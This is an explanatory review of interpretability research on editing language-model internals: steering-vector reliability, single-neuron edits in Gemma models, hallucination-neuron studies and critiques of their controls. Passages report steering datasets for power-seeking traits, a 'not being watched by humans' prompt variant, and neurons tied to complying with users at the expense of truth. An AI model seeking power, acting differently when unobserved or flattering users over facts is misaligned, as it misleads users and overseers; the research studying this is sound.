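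| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian method usually gave the most accurate probes but is the weakest for editing in most rows. The probeless ranking did worst with probes, but editing the dimensions it ranks highest usually changes the output with the fewest edits. A dimension's usefulness to a probe is therefore a poor guide to the effect of editing it.

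However, part of the probeless ranking's success may come from the size of the edit. The ranking selects the dimensions where the averages differ most, and the size of the edit is proportional to that difference. In the Spanish example, the probeless edit changed 49 percent of predictions, including about 12 percent of all predictions that changed in some unwanted way.

In the same study, the probeless lists of 100 dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish and in French share 70 dimensions at layer 7, compared with 13 expected by chance. The two languages mark number in similar ways, but the sentences are different, so this overlap is better evidence that the dimensions keep their role than a pattern within one corpus would be.

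### The same push on different prompts

Editing a dimension could have a consistent effect even if the dimension's meaning is uncertain. The most thorough tests of consistency are on steering vectors, which are directions that usually have some weight on every dimension, so the results are not direct evidence about single dimensions.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a chat model's stated opinions and personality. In each dataset, one answer to every question displays a trait, such as wanting more power. They averaged the difference between the states for the two answers to get a vector $v$, then added $\lambda v$ at one layer while the model answered new questions. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven strengths, from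 $\lambda = -1.5$ to $1.5$, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means steering works as intended on that question.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so adding the vector made the model less likely to choose the intended answer on those questions. An average can hide this. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gain is still 1.

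Some of the variation came from the format of the answers rather than the trait. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the intended answer was A as often as B, yet the model was easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" also affected how easily the model could be steered. These two factors explained much of the variation in some datasets and hardly any in others. If the intended answer had always been in the easier position, the same vector would have looked much more reliable.

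They also changed the prompt by adding an instruction such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." to the system message or the question. Steering was somewhat weaker on average, but it mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before. The rank correlation across datasets between the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. This is fairly encouraging, although a correlation between dataset averages does not show that steering still moved the answers to individual questions in the same direction.

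### When steering is reliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat. At a strength of 1, about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. An edit with no consistent direction would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so the edit was no more reliable than that on the worst dataset, even if its average effect there was positive.

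Two measurements on the training examples predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is how closely the difference between each pair of answers aligns with the average difference. The second is how large the gap between the two groups of states is along that average direction, relative to their spread. Both can be computed before any steering, and just as easily for one dimension, but none of these studies checked whether they predict anything in that case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer treatment of the same work, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple a description of many behaviours.

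The choice of prompt also affected the vector itself. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, which varied, for example, in whether they included an instruction or five worked examples. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because vectors built from different samples of 200 or more examples in one format had similarities above 0.99. Yet all seven versions steered about equally well on average. Someone who took the largest entry of such a vector as the single dimension for a behaviour could well get a different dimension after rewording the prompts.

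### Single neurons over many prompts

There is a simple reason to expect the effect of a single-dimension edit to vary as well. For a small $\delta$, adding $\delta$ to dimension $i$ changes the logit difference $m$ by about

$$\Delta m \approx \delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}.$$

After the final normalisation, changing one dimension by a fixed amount has the same effect on the logit difference between two tokens on every prompt, because the derivative is the difference between the tokens' output weights for that dimension. At earlier layers, the derivative depends on the rest of the state and can change sign between prompts.

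Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured this kind of slope for single feed-forward neurons. They used prompts about facts, such as which city is the capital of Japan, and shifted randomly chosen neurons in small steps while recording the probability of the right answer. Within a prompt, the probability changed almost linearly for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In six of the seven models, 92 to 97 percent of neurons met the linearity threshold, a correlation of at least 0.95, and in Qwen2.5-7B 65 percent did. But the slope differed from prompt to prompt, which Zhao and colleagues say limits the use of such edits for controlling a general skill. Some of that variation is unavoidable because the right answer is a different word each time.

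In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edited directions and learned features. They warn that setting a feature to one constant can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts, so in several of their methods they set it to a multiple of the largest feature value at that token. They tested the edits on 210 open-ended prompts, and success still varied between features and models.

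An effect can also be very consistent for an uninteresting reason. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. The same feed-forward neuron, number 692 in layer 14, had the strongest effect on all ten questions. It also had the strongest effect when the options were swapped and on ten new questions. Zeroing 12 neurons selected on the first ten questions reduced the right answer's margin by 27 percent on those questions and 24 percent on the new ones, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

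Replacing the 12 values with those from other capital questions, instead of zeroing them, changes nothing. The neurons hardly vary, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the average of 0.12. Zeroing them therefore removes a constant that the model needs to answer in this format, much like the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, and is not evidence that the neurons represent Paris or capitals. A claim about meaning requires consistency across prompts, but consistency is not enough, because a constant can produce it too.

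Yavuz's second experiment gave the opposite combination. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is France made the model prefer France to Paris. This kind of switch worked in 28 of 32 cases across three small models and never with random neurons. In 8 of the 28, a single neuron was enough. The groups of neurons kept their effect when Yavuz rephrased the question, but their effect was much weaker on other two-step questions. They are therefore probably not a general mechanism for two-step reasoning.

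### New names or a new template

Many tests use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for names. Suppose somebody edits a dimension on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and repeats this with 100 other pairs of names. The effect with template $t$ and names $n$ has three parts:

$$e_{tn} = \mu + a_t + b_{tn}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general effect, $a_t$ is what this template adds, and $b_{tn}$ is what the names add. Averaging over names removes most of $b_{tn}$ but leaves $\mu + a_t$, and adding more names can't separate those two terms. If the edit works only because the prompt ends in "to" or mentions a store, it will work on all 100 versions. Testing new names does rule out a quirk of "Mary", but the 100 prompts provide little more evidence than one prompt would that the effect is general.

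A new template changes the surrounding words, the positions of the names and often the last token. If the effect survives several such templates, $a_t$ is a much less likely explanation. A small rewording is a weaker test than a new template. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) tests edits that carry information about a programming task from one prompt into another, and raises the objection that when the prompts are nearly identical, such an edit does little more than swap one context for another. The edits still mostly worked when the phrasing varied, including with phrasings that weren't used to build them, but less often than with fixed wording.

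The effect of rewording a prompt should be judged against the variation between samples that use the same wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison by tracing which connections inside a model matter when it rates text, first with the original instruction and then with a reworded one. On one task with Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of 200 connections overlapped by 74.9 percent. Sets from two halves of the data with the same wording overlapped by 65 to 70 percent, and random sets by less than 5 percent. Rewording therefore made no more difference than drawing new examples. Researchers could make the same comparison with lists of important dimensions.

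None of these studies repeats an edit of one residual-stream dimension across several prompt templates. Roh and colleagues' sweep of Gemma-2-2B comes closest, but all its questions have the same four-option format.

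## Two small-scale neuron experiments on Gemma models

Two individual researchers have tested whether editing a few numbers inside small Gemma models can change the models' answers. Both edited neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, rather than individual dimensions of the residual stream. A neuron writes to nearly every dimension, and the rotation argument does not apply to it, so it is more likely than a dimension to have its own role. Finding a neuron with a clear role is therefore not evidence that any individual dimension has one.

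An experiment that ranks 2,304 dimensions by their effect, compares the top one with random dimensions and scores the answers with a script has the same problems as an experiment that does this with neurons.

One hobbyist test does examine residual dimensions, although it removes 20 at once. In *I ran an fMRI on LLMs*, jskim searched three models for the units that best separated ten categories of meaning, such as animals. Removing the 20 most selective units had about zero effect on how accurately the category could be read off, the same as removing 20 random ones. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC by up to 0.52 on average. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of a category above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) The rotation argument predicts this result, because a direction spread randomly over 3,584 dimensions has only about 5 percent of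 its squared length in its 20 largest entries. However, the post only outlines its methods, and the test apparently measures what a classifier can read from the state, not what the model writes.

### Copying neuron values from one prompt to another

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a LessWrong post based on about 20 hours of work, uses two prompts. Gemma-2-2B favours Austin on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Sacramento when San Francisco replaces Dallas. The author searched for the neurons responsible among 239,616 candidates, 9,216 in each of 26 layers. Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues gave some reason to try raw neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

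Write $a_i$ for the value of neuron $i$ at a given token. Each neuron's score is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{score}_i = \delta_i\, g_i,\qquad \delta_i = a_i^{\text{San Francisco}} - a_i^{\text{Dallas}},\qquad g_i = \frac{\partial\,[\ell(\text{Sacramento}) - \ell(\text{Austin})]}{\partial a_i}.$$

Each neuron's score is the product of how much its value differs between the prompts and how strongly a small change in that value would move the logit difference on the Dallas prompt (the gradient). A neuron can help explain why the answers differ only if its value changes between the prompts and that change affects the logit difference. The score estimates how the logit difference would change if the neuron took its San Francisco value while the model processed the Dallas prompt. Scoring all the neurons takes one run on each prompt and one gradient computation, whereas testing them one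 by one would take 239,616 runs.

The edit then adds $\alpha\delta_i$ to the chosen neurons, so at $\alpha = 1$ they take exactly their San Francisco values. In layer 19, neuron 270 had by far the highest score. The unedited model gave Austin a probability of 33.5 percent and Sacramento 0.07 percent, a logit difference (Sacramento minus Austin) of −6.15. After the edit, Sacramento's logit was 5.7 higher and its probability was 15.4 percent. Austin was still ahead by 0.43 in logit, which implies a probability of about 24 percent.

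The post's summary credits this whole effect to one neuron, but the detailed account describes an edit to several neurons at several tokens. Neuron 270 supplies roughly 70 to 80 percent of the *predicted* effect, and the prediction was too high, at 7.70 logits against a measured 5.71. If its share of the measured effect is the same, the neuron alone would add about 4.0 to 4.6 logits, which is still very large for one neuron. The post also attributes 88 percent of the effect to the last token, which is hard to reconcile with its report that the edit at several tokens was about 5.5 times as effective as a single-token baseline. Either that baseline used another token or other settings, or the 88 percent is also a prediction. Zeroing or copying neuron 270 alone, at the last token alone, would show in two runs how much of the effect comes from that neuron at that token.

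The author also mentions nine failed attempts with other approaches before this one, so the successful run followed a search over methods as well as neurons. The author chose layer 19 informally, based on earlier results.

In a further round, the author edited only the last token and searched across several layers. Sacramento overtook Austin in 9 of 12 runs, and editing five neurons in layers 18 to 25 was enough. The runs varied the settings on what appears to be the same pair of prompts, so they show that the result is not sensitive to those settings, but not whether it holds for other cities. Edits in layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect, and edits in layers 9 to 17 moved the output part of the way toward Sacramento. The author concludes that the relevant information is in the late layers. But the last token is "is" in both prompts, so its values can differ only after attention has brought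 in information about the city. Edits to that token would therefore work best in late layers regardless of where the model looks up the capital.

### A neuron that helps only within a narrow range

The second neuron, number 3428 in layer 18, was not among the main contributors. The author picked it because its value becomes strongly negative at "is" when the word introduces an answer such as the name of a capital. A negative value does not mean that a neuron suppresses anything. Its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

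$$a_i\,(w_i \cdot u_t),$$

where $w_i$ is its list of output weights and $u_t$ holds the output weights for the token. In the post's example, a value of −3.25 and a product $w_i \cdot u_t$ of −0.6 add 1.95 to the logit of "Austin". (The formula leaves out normalisation and the effect of later layers.)

This suggested that the neuron promotes the answer, so the author edited it at the last token and compared Austin with four competitors:

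| Competitor | Effect on Austin's lead |
| --- | --- |
| Sacramento | Zeroing increases it |
| Texas | Zeroing increases it slightly |
| Dallas | Zeroing reduces it by 0.13 to 0.14 |
| "the" | Adding 0.25 to 2 increases it slightly; zeroing, or a large change either way, reduces it |

If the neuron's role were to promote "Austin", it would raise "Austin" relative to all four. The author drops that reading and instead proposes that the neuron favours words with content over generic ones, but only within a narrow range of values. Zeroing fits this pattern if the neuron's actual value at this token is −3.25, because zeroing then amounts to adding 3.25, which is just outside the helpful range.

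Little evidence supports the new label, since "the" is the only generic word in the comparison. The effects are also small, as a change of 0.14 logits multiplies the odds by 1.15. The test does show that the choice of competitor can change the conclusion. Zeroing would have supported the original label if Dallas had been the only alternative, but would have contradicted it if Sacramento had been.

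### Whether the search would find large effects anyway

The post's most striking comparison uses a different pair of prompts and measures the logit difference between "Well" and "How" as the first word of a reply. Copying the 100 neurons with the highest scores shifted the difference by 11.06, while copying random neurons shifted it by 0.05. The post calls this a specificity ratio of 221.

A LessWrong commenter replied that this should surprise nobody, because even if neurons were random, one could find a small set with a large effect, especially after sorting by gradient. The commenter suggested instead making a specific claim that would surprise people in the field, of the form "neuron X does thing Y".

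A calculation supports the objection. Suppose that effects add up and that $\delta_i$ and $g_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution for each of the 239,616 neurons, so that no neuron has a role. The 100 highest products would then sum to about 680. The products of 100 random neurons would typically sum to about 10 above or below zero, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. Noise alone would thus give a ratio of almost 70, and averaging over many random sets would raise the ratio further, because the average of their sums approaches zero. A ratio of 221 therefore doesn't show that the neurons are special.

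The author first replied that the ranking uses the product and not the gradient alone, which filters out influential neurons whose values are the same in both prompts. That is true, and it improves the search. But it doesn't answer the objection to searching itself, because a search that predicts the measured outcome more accurately will also find larger effects among meaningless neurons.

Second, the high-scoring neurons are easier to interpret. Their highest value within a prompt lies on average 7.95 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. However, the spread among the top 100 is 11.62, larger than their average, so a few extreme neurons may account for much of the difference. The selection also directly favours neurons with sharp peaks, because they are more likely to differ between two prompts. The post reports a correlation of 0.39 between peak height and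 the size of $\delta_i$.

A sharp peak also doesn't establish what a neuron represents. Neuron 1330 in layer 20 was interpreted as a neuron for saying "Austin" because it peaks on "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" across a handful of prompts, and also on the "is" before the answer. Those prompts were all about Texas, so a neuron that responds to any American place name might look the same.

The author ran other controls on the capitals prompts, and the same thought experiment shows how much we can learn from each. The last column gives the result we would expect from neurons that have no role but were picked by the same ranking.

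| Control | Reported result | Expected for meaningless neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Differences permuted | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Differences with the opposite sign | Effect reverses in 12 of 12 runs | Effect reverses |
| Differences from the wrong source prompt | Moderately weaker | About half as strong |

Changing the sign of any edit small enough to act roughly linearly changes the sign of its effect, whatever the neurons do. The 12 reversals could therefore occur even under spurious correlations, although the post calls them extremely unlikely in that case. Permuting the differences (presumably among the selected neurons) breaks the match that the ranking had created between the signs of $\delta_i$ and $g_i$.

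Using the wrong source prompt doesn't separate the two cases either. Each difference is the source value minus the Dallas value, so the differences for both sources subtract the same Dallas values. If a neuron's values on the three prompts are independent, the two differences have a correlation of 0.5, and meaningless neurons would keep about half of their effect. The author takes the moderate loss as a sign that some of the neurons represent the relation between a city and its state capital, but noise would also produce a partial loss.

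Random neurons are the right control for testing whether disturbing any 100 neurons would have had the same effect. They can't show that neurons found by a search are special, because the random set was not chosen by a search. A fair test compares the best of one group with the best of another. For example, one could apply a random rotation to a layer's 9,216 activations, compute $\delta$ times gradient for each new coordinate, and copy the best ones. Rotation doesn't change the sum of these products, so the comparison measures only how concentrated the effect is. The neurons are special if five of them can flip the answer but it takes hundreds of rotated coordinates to do the same. If five rotated coordinates are also enough, the commenter is right.

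The causal result holds despite the objection, since the edit did raise Sacramento's probability about 200-fold. The post acknowledges that it covers only one base model and a few families of hand-built prompts, and that its design favours the last token. It lists rewordings, other tasks and edits of matched size as future work.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Choosing neurons on one task and editing them on another avoids much of this problem. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did so in six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, to find out whether a few neurons give away that a model is making up an answer. They identified the neurons as follows:

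1. Ask the model each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without saying it doesn't know.
2. Mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, and measure each neuron's contribution there. The measure is the length of what the neuron adds to the output of its block, divided by the length of the whole output, $\lVert a_j w_j\rVert / \lVert \sum_k a_k w_k\rVert$.
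3. Train a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers. Correct answers and all the other tokens serve as counterexamples.
4. Keep the neurons to which the classifier gives a positive weight.

The classifier chooses its weights $\theta_j$ to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j \lvert\theta_j\rvert.$$

This L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, about one neuron in 10,000 remained. Using these neurons, the classifier recognised wrong answers to TriviaQA questions with 76.9 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. It also reached 71 to 72 percent on web questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. The same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 62.0 percent on TriviaQA and 56 to 60 percent on the others, so a weak form of the signal is present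 almost anywhere. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons scored 43.1 percent on questions about things that don't exist, below both guessing and random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the values of the selected neurons by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. As $\alpha$ rose, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises and misleading passages. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply with the user at the expense of the truth. Gemma-3-4B fits this less well than the larger models. On a test of whether a model gives in to a user's doubts, its compliance rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased.

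### A replication on Gemma-3-4B

Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, repeated the experiment on this model in 2026 and then audited his own results. His classifier selected 38 of 348,160 neurons. According to his results page, *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, the classifier was right on 76.5 percent of 780 held-out answers, with a 95 percent interval of 73.6 to 79.5. The original sampling method lets some questions appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy with that overlap was 77.7 percent, so the overlap made little difference, and the detection result replicated almost exactly.

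Nguyen tested the edit on 1,000 items from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict well-known facts. An item counts as compliant if the model gives the passage's answer. In the prompt, Nguyen instructed the model to reply with a letter and to rely on its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with it. Compliance rose by 2.09 points per unit of $\alpha$, compared with 0.02 points (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.16) when sets of 38 random neurons were edited instead. On FalseQA, which consists of questions with false premises, the slope was 1.62 points per unit.

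The headline increase of 6.3 points is measured from the model with the neurons switched off ($\alpha = 0$) to the model with them at triple strength. The increase from the unedited model to triple strength is 4.5 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 6.1.

The search objection is much weaker here than in the Sacramento case. Nguyen's classifier selected neurons for predicting wrong trivia answers, without using their effect on FaithEval, and *H-Neurons* had already predicted the direction of the change. The flat line for random neurons is therefore stronger evidence. But the selected neurons may have a larger effect simply because they contribute more to their block's output. The classifier uses each neuron's share of that output, so it is unlikely to select neurons that contribute almost nothing. Many random neurons will be close to zero at any given token, and tripling a value near zero changes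 little. Random neurons from the same layers with contributions of similar size would be a better comparison.

### The top neuron and the classifier's penalty

Of the 38 neurons, neuron 4288 in layer 20 had the largest weight, at 12.17. The next largest was 7.39. In *Neuron 4288*, Nguyen describes six tests of whether this was the model's hallucination neuron. It failed all six by the standards he had set.

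The most informative test varies the penalty strength, $\lambda$. Researchers usually report its inverse, $C = 1/\lambda$, so a higher $C$ means a weaker penalty.

| $C$ | Neuron 4288 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 or less | Not selected |
| 1 | Rank 1 |
| 3 | Rank 5 |
| 10 | Rank 11 |

An L1 penalty can produce this kind of instability when neurons carry similar information. Suppose two neurons have identical values and the classifier must give them a total weight of 4. The L1 penalty is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, so a tiny advantage in the training data can give one neuron all the weight and the other none. A penalty on squared weights would be 16 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so the classifier would split the weight equally.

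The other tests gave consistent results. On its own, neuron 4288 separates wrong from right answers with an AUC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. It makes the largest contribution to the classifier's output in only 7.4 percent of cases, and zeroing it lowers accuracy by 1.03 points. Its strongest correlation with another neuron is 0.492, which leaves about three quarters of the variance unshared and is rather low for near-duplicate neurons to be the explanation.

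These all appear to be tests of the neuron's role in the classifier. They show that its weight was misleading, but not how switching off neuron 4288 alone affects the model's answers.

The number 38 also depends on the penalty. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Nguyen reports that at $C = 3$, 219 neurons have positive weights and the classifier's accuracy rises to 80.5 percent. He considers this larger set a better description of what the model does. He also concludes, for this one model, that units that are good for detecting a property are often poor places to steer it. Antverg and Belinkov had found much the same for grammar in BERT.

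### Answers that never changed and answers that a parser misread

The average increase on FaithEval came from a small share of the items. On 600 of the 1,000 items, the model followed the passage at every strength Nguyen tried, and on 262 it never did. Of the remaining 138, about 94 went from resisting the passage to following it as $\alpha$ rose, and about 32 went the other way. The net gain of about 62 items accounts for nearly all of the 6.3-point increase.

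Nguyen compares the 138 items whose answers changed to a small undecided bloc in an election, but the edit may also affect the other items. If it shifts the logit difference between two answers by 0.3 on every item, only items already within 0.3 of a tie will change answer. Recording the logit difference for each item would show whether the edit affects all of them or only those whose answers changed. The 32 items that moved the wrong way are harder to reconcile with a single tendency to comply. They make up about a quarter of the items that changed, and steering vectors are similarly unreliable on individual questions.

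Nguyen also ran FaithEval with its standard prompt, and compliance seemed to fall at high strengths. This happened because the prompt called for the exact text of the answer, while the scoring script looked for a letter. The unedited model often gave a letter anyway, but the edited model did so less and less as the strength increased. The script failed to parse 9 answers at $\alpha = 0$ and 150 at $\alpha = 3$, and counted each as resistance to the passage.

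Nguyen recovered 140 of those 150 answers by matching their text to the options. Measured compliance at $\alpha = 3$ then rose from 63.6 to 72.1 percent, so about 85 of the 140 had followed the passage. He has published this correction only for the highest strength. At $\alpha = 0$ it could change the result by at most 0.9 points, because only 9 answers were unreadable. The shape of the curve between these two strengths remains uncertain.

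This kind of error is misleading because it becomes more common as the edit gets stronger. A script that misreads 5 percent of answers at every strength only adds a little noise, but one that misreads 1 percent without the edit and 15 percent with it creates a false trend. Random controls don't reveal the error, because editing random neurons barely affects the answer format. Counting the unreadable answers at each strength takes one extra line of code and would have exposed the problem. In another test, a cap on output length cut off long answers and created a trend that largely disappeared when Nguyen let the model finish.

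### An independent check of the same neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested the method on the same Gemma model and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They labelled answers more strictly and kept neurons with either positive or negative weights. With $C = 1$, this left 9 or 10 neurons (depending on the run) for TriviaQA, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for web questions.

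Their results support the near-duplicate explanation much better than Nguyen's own correlation does. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, two selections shared an average of 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. With a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed near the top. No neuron appeared in the lists for all three datasets, but the trivia and biomedical lists shared four, far more than expected by chance.

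They also edited the neurons and measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds:

| Model and questions | Unedited | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. But their significance test compares editing the selected neurons with leaving the model unedited, not with editing random neurons. On TriviaQA, editing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and editing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of 1.0 point, or 5 questions in 500. In MedGemma, editing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching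 off the selected neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy in both models, and so did doubling them. This would be expected if any disturbance does slight harm, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons control how often the models make up answers.

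## How the rest of the network responds to an edit

In Gemma-3-4B, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy slightly, and so did doubling them. Results like this are hard to interpret because every later layer responds to the edited state. Later layers can compensate for an edit, making a dimension the model relies on seem to do nothing. They can also react strongly to a state that never occurs on ordinary text, making a dimension the model doesn't normally use seem to control the output.

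### How normalisation spreads a large edit

RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama and Qwen models, measures the overall size of a state by its root mean square,

$$\sigma(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2},$$

and divides every entry by it. The examples here leave out the gains. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) has $\sigma = 1$, so the next block receives it unchanged. Setting the first entry to 7 raises $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$, and the block receives (1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28). The three entries that nobody edited have lost 72 percent of their strength, while the edited entry has not even doubled.

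The same edit shrinks the other entries much less in a state with more dimensions. If 2,304 entries have a root mean square of 1, setting one of them to 7 shrinks the others by only 1 percent. Setting it to 48 shrinks them by 29 percent, and setting it to 200 by 77 percent.

Setting a dimension to a large value just before the final normalisation can change the logit difference between two answers even if the dimension favours neither. Suppose the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by 3 logits, and the dimension's output weights are the same for both words. Setting the dimension to 48 cuts the lead to 2.1, and setting it to 200 cuts it to 0.7. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the dimension works against "Paris".

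Repeating the edit with $\sigma$ held at its unedited value would show how much of the effect comes from this shrinking. *The Hydra Effect* also holds $\sigma$ fixed when measuring each layer's contribution to the output, because the logits are then a sum of contributions.

### Changes of length and changes of direction

A large edit to one dimension makes the state longer and also turns it. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested the two changes separately in Pythia-410M. They moved each state $h$ by a fixed distance $\delta$ in one of two ways. To change only the length, they multiplied $h$ by $1 \pm \delta/\lVert h\rVert$. To change only the direction, they rotated $h$ towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

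$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

They did this at every token in layers 8 to 15, where states have a length of about 15 to 25. The table shows the increase in prediction error on 281 Wikipedia sentences and the accuracy on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should assign a higher probability to the first.

| Distance moved | Added loss: length | Added loss: direction | Agreement accuracy: length | Agreement accuracy: direction |
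| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Changing the direction raised the prediction error far more, by a factor of about 43 at the smallest distance, but the other change lowered agreement accuracy more. At a distance of 5, rotation multiplied perplexity by more than 40 but lowered agreement accuracy by only 1.6 points, so which change looks more harmful depends on the measure.

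Changing the length of the state changes how much each block's update counts, even though normalisation removes the length before the block reads the state. The block still adds its update to the stream at the usual size, so if the stream is twice as long, the update counts for half as much relative to what earlier layers added. Vardhan and Teja also suggest that length gives the model information about how deep a word sits in the grammatical structure of the sentence, but the correlation behind this suggestion is 0.142, which accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance.

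Rotations also did more damage than changes of length in larger Pythia models and in OPT models, which all use standard layer normalisation. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length did about five times more damage than rotations. Normalisation may not be the reason, since TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other ways too. Either way, the Pythia figures are a poor guide to Llama or Qwen.

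The difference between changing a state's length and changing its direction affects the choice of control for single-dimension edits. A small edit to an ordinary dimension mostly rotates the state. For example, if the entry is 1 in a state of length 48, only 1/48 of the edit points along the state. If a dimension makes up half of the squared length, an edit to it lies at 45 degrees to the state and changes length and direction about equally. A control that adds the same amount to a random ordinary dimension therefore disturbs the state differently from an edit to an outlier.

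### Small edits that change almost nothing

A network can also be nearly insensitive to an edit until the edit reaches a certain size. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this by moving the state gradually from one prompt's value to another's. They worked with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion:

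1. Run prompts A and B through the first layer and record the states $h_A$ and $h_B$ at the last token.
2. Run prompt A again, but replace that state with $h_A + \alpha(h_B - h_A)$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how far the state after the last layer has moved from its unedited value, as a share of the distance at $\alpha = 1$.

In Qwen2-0.5B, when two prompts called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, jumped within a narrow range of $\alpha$, and then hardly changed again. One such pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space contains large stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts share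 a region.

They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, each a ten-word fragment from an English book. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. So the stable regions develop during training.

Suppose the output follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve whose steepest slope is five times that of a straight line. Moving a quarter of the way then produces less than 1 percent of the change, and moving three quarters of the way produces more than 99 percent. A researcher who tests only one of these strengths will therefore report either no effect or complete control, depending on which one they choose. Estimates from the gradient at the unedited state will also be far too low, because the curve is almost flat there.

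This pattern may not hold for single-dimension edits, for two reasons. Janiak and colleagues moved the whole state along a line between two real states, and a single-dimension edit soon leaves any such line. They also name Gemma as an exception, but give no numbers. In the Sacramento experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the author measured a smaller shift than the gradient predicted, so there was no sign of a flat start. But sensitivity can vary with the size of an edit in other ways, as with the Gemma neuron that seemed to help only within a narrow range.

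### Later layers that make up for a loss

An edit that is large enough to matter may still fail to change the output because later layers compensate. Researchers measure this by comparing two effects. Write $\ell$ for the logit of the answer:

- The total effect is the change in $\ell$ when the whole network is free to respond to the edit.
- The direct effect is the change in $\ell$ when every other component keeps the output it had without the edit.

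The total effect of an edit is its direct effect plus the response of the later layers. If the direct effect is −2 and the later layers add 1.4, the total effect is −0.6.

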